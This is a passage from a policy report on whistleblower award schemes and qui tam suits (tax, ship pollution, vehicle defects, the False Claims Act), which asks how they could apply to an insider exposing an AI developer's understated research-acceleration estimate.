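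The long wait for payment comes mostly from the tax process. The IRS pays awards out of the money it collects, so it has to finish the tax case first. Auditors examine the return, and the taxpayer can appeal within the IRS and then go to court. After the IRS collects the money, it generally waits about two more years before paying the whistleblower, until the taxpayer can no longer claim a refund. If several whistleblowers contributed to one case, a lawsuit by any of them over their share delays payment to all of them.

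An average mandatory award took nearly eleven years, but the Whistleblower Office's own work took up only 1.1 of them. Once a claim had met every legal condition, the office paid it within 48 days on average. To speed things up, the office now pays for the finished parts of a claim while the rest continues, and these partial payments made up $109.4 million of the 2024 total.

These averages describe people who came forward around 2013 or 2014. Recent changes suggest that someone who files today may wait longer. The IRS (2026) reported in July that a new online form had brought submissions to unprecedented levels. Its audit and collection staff had shrunk by almost 10,000 since fiscal 2024, to 17,517 in January 2026, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026). Audit revenue fell by 35% in fiscal 2025.

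The IRS can use a tip as soon as it arrives, but slow payment makes the award worth less to the person deciding whether to send one. $1 million due in eleven years is worth about $585,000 today to an engineer who discounts future money at 5% a year.

Britain recently adopted a similar scheme. Its tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), used to pay informants without a set formula, and its rewards totaled about £1 million in the 2023/24 tax year, according to Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025). Under the new rules, an informant whose information leads HMRC to collect at least £1.5 million in tax can receive 15% to 30% of the tax collected, excluding penalties and interest. An informant in the smallest qualifying case could therefore receive £225,000 to £450,000.

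The law firm says the scheme is modelled on the American one, but the scheme lacks the guarantee that Congress added in 2006. *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion*, HMRC's guidance for informants, says that rewards are at HMRC's discretion. HMRC won't pay for anonymous tips or for information it could have found through routine checks, and it won't pay people already legally required to disclose the information. It also tells informants not to look for more evidence before they report.

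Neither tax scheme would cover the invented example, because a company that reports 1.4x instead of 2.5x to a safety agency has not underpaid any tax. The American law counts penalties for "violations of reporting requirements" as proceeds, but only under laws that the IRS administers, enforces or investigates. A false claim for the research tax credit would be a separate matter, since the credit depends on what a company spends on research, not on how fast the research goes.

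### Ships' oil logs

Water mixed with leaked oil collects at the bottom of a ship. Under MARPOL, an international treaty on pollution from ships, a crew may pump this water into the sea only after cleaning equipment has removed nearly all the oil. The crew must log each discharge or transfer in an oil record book. Cleaning the water or paying a port to take it costs money, so some engineers pump it overboard through a bypass, known as a magic pipe, and leave the discharge out of the book.

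The United States usually cannot prosecute a foreign ship for dumping oil on the high seas, but it can prosecute the ship for arriving in an American port with a false record book. A federal appeals court upheld this approach in *United States v. Ionia Management* (2009), ruling that a foreign ship must have an accurate book when it enters American waters. The prosecutor may still need to prove the dumping to show that the book is false.

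The U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations* (2018) makes a knowing violation a felony and lets the court pay up to half the fine to the person whose information led to the conviction. It sets no minimum fine and guarantees that person no share of it. According to the court order *Chartworld Whistleblower Award* (2020), a federal judge in a case against two shipping companies could award one claimant up to $450,000, half of a $900,000 fine, and both sides agreed that the decision was entirely the judge's.

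The case of the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* shows how an insider can expose a forged record. In August 2013, a newly hired engineer discovered that colleagues had used a bypass pipe, known as a "magic pipe", to dump oily waste off the English coast. He photographed the pipe, left the ship at Southampton and reported the dumping to the British authorities.

According to the US Justice Department, the engineers on board had run clean seawater through the ship's monitoring equipment during the discharge, so the equipment's digital record showed a lawful discharge. An inspector who compared the log with that record would have found that they agreed. After the new engineer left, his superiors had the pipe removed and told other crew members to lie. But the British authorities gave the US Coast Guard photographs taken before and after the removal. Coast Guard officers examined the ship when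 it reached New York that September, and some of the crew lied to them.

Princess Cruise Lines agreed in December 2016 to plead guilty to seven felonies and pay $40 million. The court awarded the engineer about $1 million, or 2.5% of the total, but it could draw an award only from the part of the $40 million that was fines under the pollution statute.

Smaller cases can give crew members a larger share. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Cases under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPs)* describes a shipping company, DWM, whose crew used an emergency pumping system to dump waste between April and June 2020. The chief engineer admitted lying to a Coast Guard inspector about the accuracy of the logs. DWM paid a $2 million fine, and three crew members who helped the investigation received $150,000 each.

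Whistleblowers played a part in 76% of successful prosecutions under the ship pollution act between 1993 and 2017, and the average award was 28.8%, according to Pollock Cohen's *Act to Prevent Pollution on Ships*. Prosecutors therefore rely heavily on crews for the cases they win, but the 76% figure doesn't measure what share of illegal dumping they catch, or how many of those crew members would have spoken without the prospect of money.

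### Vehicle defect reports

American law requires a carmaker to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about a safety defect within five working days of determining that one exists. The company does much of the investigating itself, and a recall can cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, so it has a reason to call a defect minor or delay deciding that one exists.

Congress created a whistleblower award programme for the car industry in 2015. According to Mayer Brown (2024), NHTSA may pay 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects in a case that brings in more than $1 million. Employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers can qualify. If their company has a reporting system that protects them from retaliation, they generally have to use it first, unless they have good reason to fear retaliation anyway. NHTSA could make awards from the start, but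 it did not finish the detailed rules until December 2024.

NHTSA's first whistleblower award went to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at the South Korean carmaker Hyundai. In 2016, he flew to Washington with an internal report from the company's quality control team (Posky, 2021, *NHTSA Gives Hyundai Safety Whistleblower $24 Million*). Kim told NHTSA that Hyundai was failing to deal with a design flaw connected with its Theta II engines (Insurance Journal, 2021). The defect could make cars stall at high speed and catch fire, according to Constantine Cannon, the law firm that represented him.

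In November 2020, Hyundai and its affiliate Kia accepted orders from NHTSA. The agency assessed that they had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and had given it inaccurate information about the engine defects, according to its list of awards. The companies agreed to combined penalties of up to $210 million, according to Constantine Cannon (2021).

Kim received $24.3 million in November 2021, five years after his trip. The award was the legal maximum of 30%, but NHTSA applied that rate only to the $81 million the government collected in cash. The rest of the $210 million consisted of deferred penalties and money the companies had to spend on safety. If they had paid the whole sum in cash, 30% would have come to $63 million. An agency that accepts safety spending in place of a fine may get better safety work from the company, but it also reduces the award that future insiders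 can expect for reporting.

### What made the false records provable

In all three programmes, investigators could compare the false record with something its author did not fully control.

| Record | What can contradict it | Nearest equivalent for an acceleration figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tax return | Accounts, invoices and bank records, many of them held by other people | Computing bills, which show spending but not speed |
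| Oil record book | A bypass pipe, photographs, the testimony of several crew members | Saved files and messages, and colleagues who saw the estimate |
| Defect report | Dated internal studies, and engines that fail on the road | Dated internal estimates, but no visible failure |

Tax awards are the least useful precedent here. When a company hides income, the customer who paid it or the bank that received the money often has a matching record, but nobody outside an AI developer has a comparable record showing that it finished seven and a half months' worth of research in three months. A cloud provider might know how much computing power the developer used, but not how long the same research would have taken people.

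The ship cases depend on a physical fact, whether oily water went through the pipe, and a photograph can help to settle it even if the photographer knows nothing about the company's finances. A photograph could not settle whether the true multiple was 1.4x or 2.5x, because both are estimates. But whether someone at the AI developer produced an estimate of 2.5x before it filed 1.4x is also a question of fact, and a saved document or a colleague's testimony could answer it.

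American prosecutors dealt with illegal dumping at sea by charging ships with carrying false record books instead of with the dumping itself. A rule for AI developers could likewise require each company to file its best estimate of how fast its research is moving, along with the evidence behind it. The agency would then have to show that the company held back its real estimate, but would not have to measure that speed itself.

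Kim's case is the closest to the invented example. He brought the regulator a document in which the company's own specialists described a problem, and what the company knew and when was central to the case. The engineer with the 2.5x estimate would be doing much the same. But NHTSA's engineers could also take a Theta II engine apart, and drivers were reporting stalls and fires. If an AI company said that its internal estimate was a rough draft with a faulty method, the agency would have no comparable physical evidence and would need more internal evidence, such as emails in which managers relied on the higher figure to plan their next model.

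The *Caribbean Princess* case also shows why the timing of a tip matters. The engineers removed the pipe soon after their colleague left, and an AI company could revise or delete an estimate even faster. The vehicle programme's preference for internal reporting would be risky here, because an employee who complained to management first would warn the people able to change the file. Digital copies and access logs might survive, but the agency would have to secure them quickly.

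The payment formulas would work less well for AI reports than the methods of proof, at least at current penalty levels. The vehicle programme pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation, so the engineer would get nothing under its formula for exposing a single false report. The mandatory tax award would not apply either, because its threshold is $2 million. The ship formula has no threshold and could pay up to $500,000. Under the July federal bill's penalties, the vehicle formula could pay as much as $27 million for a violation lasting three months.

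The same award is also larger relative to some insiders' pay than to others'. The $150,000 that each DWM crew member received is several years' pay for many merchant sailors. A senior researcher at a leading AI company can earn that in a few months, and even the $500,000 maximum under the ship formula might be less than the researcher earns in a year.

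## False Claims Act suits by private persons

The SEC, the IRS and NHTSA each decide whether to act on a tip. An insider who files a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act can often continue the case even if the government declines to take part. But the Act covers false claims on government money, so the engineer would have to connect the 1.4x figure to a federal payment.

Congress passed the Act in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army, and offered private persons half of what their suits recovered. By the 1940s, some private plaintiffs were copying government indictments into their own complaints. In 1943, Congress barred suits based on information the government already had and cut the reward, and qui tam suits nearly disappeared. Congress revived them in 1986 after a series of defence scandals, including one over a $640 toilet seat, as Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce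 Uncertainty Over Public Authority* recounts.

### How a suit proceeds

A relator files a complaint in federal court under seal, so that neither the public nor the defendant can see it, and gives the Justice Department a written account of the evidence. The seal lasts 60 days, but judges often extend it for years. While the government investigates, the relator must keep even the existence of the case secret, according to Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage Whistleblower Case Ends In $22.5 Million Independence Blue Cross Settlement*.

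Secrecy would help in the invented example because investigators could start work before the company knew an employee had sued. The secrecy would not last once investigators demanded documents about a single quarter's estimate.

The government then chooses whether to join the case and take primary responsibility for it. If it declines, the relator can carry on alone. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, Judge Don Willett (2026) stressed that the claims still belong to the government, which can step in later for good cause and ask the court to dismiss the suit over the relator's objection. Under a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, judges should grant that request in all but exceptional cases.

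A successful relator receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the government joined the suit and 25% to 30% if it did not, plus reasonable legal costs, according to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act’s* (2025). The health insurer Independence Blue Cross paid $22.5 million in its case without admitting wrongdoing, and the whistleblower received $3.825 million, or 17%.

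Recoveries can be large because the Act makes defendants pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 (at 2025 rates) for each false claim. A supplier that overcharged the government by $10 million in 100 invoices could owe $30 million in damages and almost $3 million in penalties.

A relator's chances depend heavily on whether the government joins the suit. According to Mondaq, the Justice Department joined about a quarter of qui tam suits between January 2009 and June 2020. Roughly 90% of the suits it joined settled, compared with 10% of those it declined. Overall, then, about 30% of suits settled, and the government had joined about three quarters of those. The gap between 90% and 10% overstates the effect of the government's help, since the department tends to pick the stronger cases.

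Relators who proceed without the government now face a greater risk of dismissal. Since September 2026, Justice Department lawyers have had to consider dismissal in every case before they decline to join. They can also seek dismissal for lack of merit, even if the complaint looks plausible on its face. Jones Day's *DOJ Announces Significant Changes To Justice Manual* (2026) warns that this could reach cases in which the department investigated the allegations and could not substantiate them. A suit over a disputed research estimate could easily be such a case. The department dismissed about 25 qui tam suits in 2025, up from an average of about six a year under the previous administration, though that is still a small share of the suits filed.

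### Rules that stop suits early

Only the first relator to sue over a particular fraud can proceed while that case is pending. If two engineers knew about the 2.5x estimate, the second to file would normally be barred, even if that engineer had better documents.

Another rule bars people from suing if they merely repeat public information. A court must generally dismiss a suit if substantially the same allegations have appeared in the news media, a federal report or certain federal hearings, unless the government objects or the relator is an "original source". An original source either told the government before the allegations became public, or has independent knowledge that materially adds to them and shared that knowledge with the government before suing. If a newspaper reported that an AI company was understating its research speed, an engineer with the dated estimate could probably still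 sue, but a reader who only compared the article with the filing could not. Law360's *Big Pharma Cos. Want 340B Drug Price FCA Suit Tossed* reports that four drug companies in a pending California case are using this rule against allegations that they filed false ceiling prices.

Federal courts also require anyone who alleges fraud to describe it in detail, including who made the false statement, when, and why it was false. A relator who accused a hospital company of improper medical practices lost because she did not connect them to any false Medicare bill, as A&O Shearman's *Fifth Circuit Judge Renews Scrutiny Of FCA’s Qui Tam Constitutionality* explains. The engineer would have a similar problem, because a researcher may know who calculated 2.5x and who filed 1.4x without having seen an invoice to a federal agency. Some appeals courts expect the relator to identify an actual false claim,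 while others accept details that make one very likely.

### The record totals for 2025

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, well above the previous record of 980, set a year earlier. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that more than $5.3 billion of the year's total came from qui tam cases. Much of it came from suits filed in earlier years, so dividing it by 1,297 would not give the value of a typical suit.

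Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion of the $6.8 billion, or about 84%. Public programmes pay enormous numbers of bills from hospitals, insurers and drug companies, so a false statement in that industry usually involves a payment. The rest came from all other cases, from weapons contracts to evaded customs duties.

The total also includes judgments that the government may never collect in full. A court entered a $1.64 billion judgment against the drug company Janssen in March 2025, and the company appealed. If the department included that judgment, as seems likely from its date, it made up almost a quarter of the year's total. In July 2025, a judge ordered the pharmacy company Omnicare and its parent, CVS, to pay $949 million. Omnicare filed for bankruptcy two months later.

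### Connecting a false figure to a payment

A company does not violate the Act merely by lying to a regulator. The court in *Jackson* wrote that the Act "does not serve as a general vehicle for policing regulatory noncompliance", as quoted in Sheppard's *Fifth Circuit* (2026).

The most obvious connection between the Act and AI developers is sales to the government. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded OpenAI and three other AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. Suppose the company in the invented example sells a federal agency $40 million of AI services a year, under a contract that requires it to obey AI reporting laws. The engineer could argue that each invoice was false because the company implied, by asking for payment, that it had followed the contract.

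The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic where many staff lacked the required licences or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, using codes for specific services and types of staff. The Court held that such a bill can be a misleading half-truth if it omits violations of important rules. But it called the test of materiality "demanding", because the violation must matter to the government's decision to pay. Labelling a rule a condition of payment in a contract does not by itself make it material. If an agency knows about a violation and still pays in full, that is strong evidence that the violation was immaterial.

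The 1.4x figure could easily fail this test. It was material to the safety agency, but the agency buying the AI services might not care. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters would probably still pay if it learned that the developer's research was moving faster than reported. A defence agency that had chosen the developer partly for its safety record might refuse to pay. The engineer would want evidence that the agency had refused in similar cases.

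The engineer could instead argue that the government would never have bought the model if the safety agency had known the truth. Brook Jackson made a similar argument in the case that Judge Willett decided. She worked for about two weeks at a company running trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and alleged that Pfizer had given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) manipulated data. She argued that with honest data, the FDA would not have authorised the vaccine and the government would not have bought it. The government first declined to join her suit, then intervened to have it dismissed. It said that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden the agencies involved. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026 without deciding whether her allegations were true.

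Courts have disagreed about this kind of argument. In 2016, a federal appeals court in Boston rejected a suit claiming that a medical device company had misled the FDA, largely because the FDA had left its approval in place after learning of the allegations. A year later, an appeals court in San Francisco let a similar suit against the drug company Gilead continue. An engineer who sued over an AI model would have a much stronger case if the safety agency had restricted the model after learning of the allegations.

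Cybersecurity cases show how a false compliance score can lead to a settlement. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, had to report how well it met a federal security standard, on a scale from -203 to 110. In January 2021, it gave itself 104. A consultant told MORSECORP in July 2022 that the true score was -142, but the company did not correct its report until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. In March 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000.

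MORSECORP's two scores look much like 1.4x and 2.5x, except that an outsider can check the arithmetic behind them, because the security standard lists its requirements and assigns points to each. Research speed has no such agreed scale. MORSECORP's contracts also required the security measures it was scoring, which tied the false score directly to its work for the government.

A relator can sometimes recover money in such a case without the government's help. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a suit by its former head of cybersecurity, who said it had misled the government about how well it met security rules. The Justice Department had declined to join the suit, which settled on the second day of trial. He received $2.61 million.

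Even with a proven connection, the award would depend on how the court measured the government's loss. If the agency received $40 million worth of working software, its loss might be nothing. The engineer could then claim a share only of the penalties, which for twelve monthly invoices would total at most about $340,000. A 30% share would be about $100,000. If the court instead treated the whole $40 million as lost, triple damages would be $120 million, and an engineer who won alone could receive $30 million to $36 million. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let a jury assume that a contractor's work was worthless just because the contractor had hidden conflicts of interest. A low contract price also limits damages. In August 2025, OpenAI offered federal agencies its chatbot for $1 each for a year, so triple damages for an agency that lost the full price would be $3.

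Research grants avoid some of this difficulty because the government receives no product that it can value separately. In a 2012 case about a medical research grant, a federal appeals court in New York allowed damages based on the full amount paid. Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 to settle allegations that it had used fabricated data to win and keep federal grants, and the former employee who sued received $33.75 million. But the largest AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers rather than from grants.

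The Act also makes people liable for hiding money they owe the government, which lawyers call a *reverse false claim*. For example, an importer can be liable for lying about where goods were made to avoid customs duty. The engineer might argue that the company was hiding the fine it would owe for its false report. A federal appeals court in New Orleans rejected that reasoning in 2016, in a suit accusing the chemical company DuPont of failing to report gas leaks to the Environmental Protection Agency. The court held that a company does not owe a regulatory fine until someone imposes it. More recently, a Pennsylvania judge dismissed the reverse false claim in a suit over Philips breathing machines but let most of the suit continue, according to *Philips Can't Escape FCA Suit Over Chinese-Made CPAPs* (Jarvis, 2026).

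Legislators could get around the DuPont ruling by making developers pay a fee that depends on the figure they report. If every developer at or above 2x had to pay $10 million toward the cost of its review, the company that filed 1.4x would have concealed a $10 million debt. Triple damages would be $30 million, and a successful relator would receive between $4.5 million and $9 million.

### Private suits when the government has lost nothing

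Congress could also write a new law allowing private suits over false AI reports even when no government payment is involved. The first obstacle is *standing*, the rule that a person needs a concrete stake in a dispute to bring it to federal court. A false filing does not harm an engineer the way fraud harms a customer.

In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court explained why False Claims Act relators have standing. A former lawyer for a state agency alleged that the agency had overcharged the federal government for its employees' time. The Court reasoned that the government had suffered the injury and that Congress had assigned part of the government's claim for damages to the relator, much as a creditor can sell a debt. The lawyer still lost because the Act does not let private persons sue a state.

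A false safety report gives the government no claim for lost money that it could assign to a private person. The government has only the injury it suffers whenever someone breaks its laws. Suits over false patent marking tested whether that injury is enough to support a private suit. Federal law prohibits companies from marking products with false patent numbers to deceive the public, since a false mark can scare off competitors. Until 2011, anyone could sue over a violation and keep half the fine.

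The maximum fine was $500 per offence, and for years many courts treated a whole run of products as one offence, so few people sued, since they could win at most $250. In December 2009, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled in *Forest Group v. Bon Tool*, a case about construction stilts, that every falsely marked article was a separate offence. Judges could still set a tiny fine for each article, but the possible totals became enormous.

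Hundreds of suits followed. Many concerned expired patents, which anyone could find by checking the number on a package against public records. One patent lawyer sued Solo Cup over more than 21 billion disposable cup lids. At $500 each, the fine would have exceeded $10 trillion. Solo won in 2010 because it had not intended to deceive anyone. It had followed legal advice to replace its marked moulds gradually as they wore out.

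Another patent lawyer sued the clothing company Brooks Brothers for marking bow ties with patents that had expired in the 1950s. In *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that he had standing even if the false marks had cost the government nothing. The court reasoned that violating the ban on false marking injured the government, and that Congress could assign the government's claim to a private person. The ruling suggests that Congress could do the same for false reports by AI developers, but the Supreme Court has never confirmed this.

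In September 2011, Congress ended private suits to collect the fine for false patent marking. Only the federal government can now sue for the fine, and private persons can claim damages only if the false mark injured them as competitors. Congress also made it legal to leave an expired patent number on a product, and applied the changes to pending cases.

A law on AI reports would be less open to outsiders suing for quick profit, because the evidence of an understatement is inside the company. It could still repeat the patent law's mistake of letting penalties multiply regardless of harm. Under the July federal bill's daily penalties, even a company that had made an honest estimate might find it cheaper to settle than to go to trial. The patent law also lacked the safeguards of the False Claims Act, which gives the government time to investigate in secret and the power to dismiss a suit. In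 early 2011, a federal judge in Ohio held the private patent suits unconstitutional because the government had so little control over them.

### The constitutional dispute

The same objection now threatens the False Claims Act itself. Opponents of qui tam suits rely on three clauses of Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president. Holland & Knight's *Tick Tock* sets out their arguments. Under the Appointments Clause, they say, relators are government officers whom nobody has appointed. Under the Vesting Clause, only the executive branch can pursue claims in the government's name. Under the Take Care Clause, the president must see that the laws are faithfully executed, and cannot do so if private persons decide whom to sue.

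Justice Clarence Thomas raised these doubts in a 2023 dissent, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett said the Court should consider them in a suitable case. In 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle in Florida became the first judge to strike down the qui tam provisions. In that case, Clarissa Zafirov had accused her former employer and others of exaggerating patients' illnesses to get larger Medicare payments. Mizelle dismissed the suit, reasoning that Zafirov had in effect appointed herself to a federal office.

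On September 1, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Eleventh Circuit overturned that decision in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*. The panel reasoned that an officer must hold a continuing position, and a relator's role ends with the case. Relators also draw no government salary, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes. According to another firm, Seyfarth, the panel relied on Supreme Court cases from 1879 and 1890. The 1879 case concerned a surgeon who examined pension applicants when asked and took a fee for each examination.

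Opponents of the Act told another appeals court that a relator's position must outlast the person who holds it, because the estate can take over the case when the relator dies. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* explains that the Eleventh Circuit disagreed with this view, reasoning that the estate only continues the case on the relator's behalf and that no new relator takes the job.

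The panel did not decide whether relators exercise "significant authority", the other part of the test for an officer. It sent the Vesting and Take Care arguments back to the Florida court. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) points out that Mizelle has already written there that relators exercise "core executive power". On November 12, the Eleventh Circuit returned a second case, which alleges fraud on a programme for disadvantaged small businesses, to a lower court, according to Minsky's *11th Circ. Revives Fla. Small Biz Qui Tam After Key Ruling* (2026).

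No federal appeals court appears to have struck down the qui tam provisions. Crowell's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* lists the Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits as agreeing with the Eleventh, and the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge in May 2026. Defenders also have historical support. Bloomberg Law's *False Claims Act Backed by Judges Since ‘Outlier’ Decision* (2026) quotes Stanford law professor Diego Zambrano as saying that qui tam suits "were legion before, during, and after the founding".

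The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, looks the most likely to stop upholding these suits. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote of their "constitutional flaws" in a case where the court threw out a $28.7 million judgment for other reasons, according to Sidley's *Fifth Circuit Concurrence Finds FCA’s Qui Tam Device Unconstitutional* (2025). Judge James Ho later asked the full court to reconsider its 2001 decision upholding the suits. Judge Willett voiced similar doubts in a separate opinion in *Jackson*, according to *Suing the Government in the Government’s Name* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site. None of these opinions binds other judges, but the same court is considering a direct challenge in *Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas*, which concerns a Medicare judgment that Bloomberg Law puts at $16.5 million. The Justice Department has joined that case to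 defend the Act. The U.S. Chamber (2026), a business lobby, argues that the judgment sought is also an unconstitutionally excessive fine.

Janssen's appeal raises the same issues in the Third Circuit, which heard arguments in March 2026 and then sent the parties to mediation. Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate* reports that two of the three judges asked about a narrower ruling that would block only suits the government had declined to join. Under such a ruling, insiders could still file and hope that the government took over, but they would lose the chance to continue alone, which is the main advantage of a qui tam suit over a tip to an agency.

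The government's control over qui tam suits is the best answer to the Vesting and Take Care objections, because a relator who can proceed only as long as the Justice Department allows it takes little power from the president. But the more readily the department dismisses suits, the less an insider can rely on the Act when the government would prefer to leave a company alone. An administration that saw a leading AI developer as a national asset could end the engineer's suit, as the government ended Jackson's.

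A new federal law letting private persons sue over false AI reports would probably be harder to defend as constitutional than the existing Act. The government's claim to money it was cheated out of resembles a debt, which an owner can ordinarily assign to someone else. A penalty for misleading a safety agency looks more like law enforcement, the part of executive power that critics most want to keep out of private hands.

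Article II does not bind the states, and California already allows similar suits. Its Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 lets employees sue for penalties over violations of state labour law that affected them, and since 2024 employees have received 35% of the penalties. The state's supreme court called these suits a type of qui tam action in 2014 and rejected the argument that they violate the separation of powers. The legislature could add private suits to SB 53, but under the act's current $1 million cap, a 35% share would be at most $350,000. A lawyer working for a third of that would earn less than $120,000, and few would sue one of the world's richest companies for that amount.

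## Evidence that paying for tips uncovers or deters misreporting

Every award scheme described so far is based on the assumption that money brings out information the authorities would otherwise miss. Nobody appears to have tested this on reports by AI developers. Economists have tested it on overbilling of American health programmes and on misleading company accounts, and most of their results support paying for tips. Nobody can count the frauds that never came to light, so researchers can show that employees exposed more of the known frauds, or that suspicious billing fell after a lawsuit, but not what share of all fraud the authorities caught.

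### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who first brings frauds at large American companies to light. Their sample was 216 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 against companies with at least $750 million in assets, excluding suits that were dismissed or settled for small sums. They read about 800 news articles per case to find who first drew attention to the fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called its whistleblower, because she supplied inside details only later.

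Employees exposed 17% of the frauds. The media and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

The study compared health care with other industries to see whether money mattered. The government pays much of the country's medical bill, so an employee who exposes health care fraud can often bring a qui tam suit. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. The gap remained after the study accounted for regulation and for the number of management layers in each industry's companies.

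That is a large difference, but the whole sample contained just 27 employee whistleblowers, and only some of them worked in health care. Medical staff may also speak up more readily because they see patients harmed. And employees could account for a larger share of exposed frauds without increasing the total, if some of them reported frauds that a regulator was about to find.

### Larger rewards and stronger cases

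*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) came closer to a natural experiment. It covered 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012. During that period, three federal appeals courts issued rulings that raised the likely reward in their own regions but not elsewhere. In 2002, for example, the Eighth Circuit decided that damages could exceed the amount in the relator's first complaint.

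After such rulings, the affected courts received 6.9% more qui tam suits than they otherwise would have. The Justice Department investigated each suit for 36.5% longer on average. The share of suits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. These results suggest that the larger rewards did not mainly attract worthless suits, which the department would likely have dropped quickly and joined less often.

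The evidence that rewards increased the number of suits is better than the evidence about the suits' quality. One of the three rulings, by the Ninth Circuit in 1994, stopped the government from influencing settlements in suits it had not joined. That could have produced more settlements even if the suits were no stronger. Dey and colleagues note that the ruling could also have led the department to join more suits to prevent collusion. But they found smaller effects in cases the government brought on its own, so a general change in the department's habits probably doesn't explain the results. A cautious reading is that higher rewards brought in somewhat more suits without making the average suit noticeably worse.

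The 6.9% also measures what happened when an existing reward grew. An agency that introduced awards for the first time might see a much larger response.

Whistleblowers may also contribute once a case exists, even though regulators can demand documents and question employees without them. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared federal cases over misleading accounts that involved whistleblowers with those that didn't. Whistleblowers were identified partly through 934 complaints from employees who said their companies had punished them for reporting financial misconduct. Cases with a whistleblower ended in higher penalties for companies and employees and longer prison sentences for executives, and regulators started proceedings sooner.

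An earlier version of the research, which used a different sample, gives an idea of the size of the effect. In Call, Martin and colleagues (2015), *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, 145 of 1,133 cases between 1978 and 2012 involved a whistleblower. Companies in those cases paid about $77 million more on average than in the other cases, after adjustments for the seriousness of the violation and other factors. The process also took about ten months longer.

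Whistleblowers may simply come forward in the worst cases. The study adjusted for measurable differences, such as the fall in the share price when the news broke, but a fraud can be worse in ways that no database records. The study is also only indirect evidence for awards, since the SEC's programme did not exist for most of the period it covers. It supports the view that inside information is useful to investigators, whether or not anyone pays for it.

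### Less overbilling after Medicare lawsuits

The strongest claim for qui tam suits is that they save far more than they recover. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) grouped similar lawsuits involving Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people. He studied the four largest groups he could trace in Medicare's payment records.

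To estimate what Medicare would have spent without the lawsuits, he used a weighted mix of other spending that had once grown in the same way, even if in different years. He counted the savings over the five years after the first suit in each group and subtracted any increase in spending on substitute treatments.

| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated savings |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated claims for very expensive patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
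| Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Unnecessary hospital stays after a spine procedure | $214 million | $281 million |
| Unnecessary hospital admissions | $172 million | about $1.2 billion |

Savings total $18.9 billion and settlements $1.9 billion, but more than nine tenths of the savings come from the first row. Medicare paid hospitals extra for unusually expensive patients, and hospitals could get more of this money by manipulating the costs they reported. These payments exceeded $500 million a month when a whistleblower sued the hospital chain Tenet in November 2002, and they fell by more than half afterwards. However, Medicare also changed the payment formula in 2003 to close the loophole. The lawsuits may have hastened that change, but a regulator could have made it without them.

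In the other three groups, savings were about $1.5 billion, compared with nearly $1 billion in settlements. That is still a good return, since Leder-Luis estimates that the federal government spent at most $108.5 million on all health care qui tam suits in 2018. The Botox figure is negative because spending rose after the lawsuits. Regulators approved the drug for migraine about two months after its maker settled, so doctors could then lawfully do much of what the whistleblowers had complained about.

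The total also depends on how spending would have changed without the suits. If spending had stayed flat from the day of each lawsuit, the savings would be $5.56 billion, less than a third of the main estimate but almost three times the settlements. The four groups are large, successful cases that make up about 7% of health care whistleblower settlements, so they can't represent the typical suit. Leder-Luis also does not estimate how much fraud Medicare would suffer without the qui tam system.

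### Cleaner accounts after the SEC began paying

Awards could also deter fraud at companies where nobody has reported anything, because managers fear that someone will. This deterrent effect is hard to measure for the SEC programme because it covered every listed American company from 2011, so there is no obvious comparison group.

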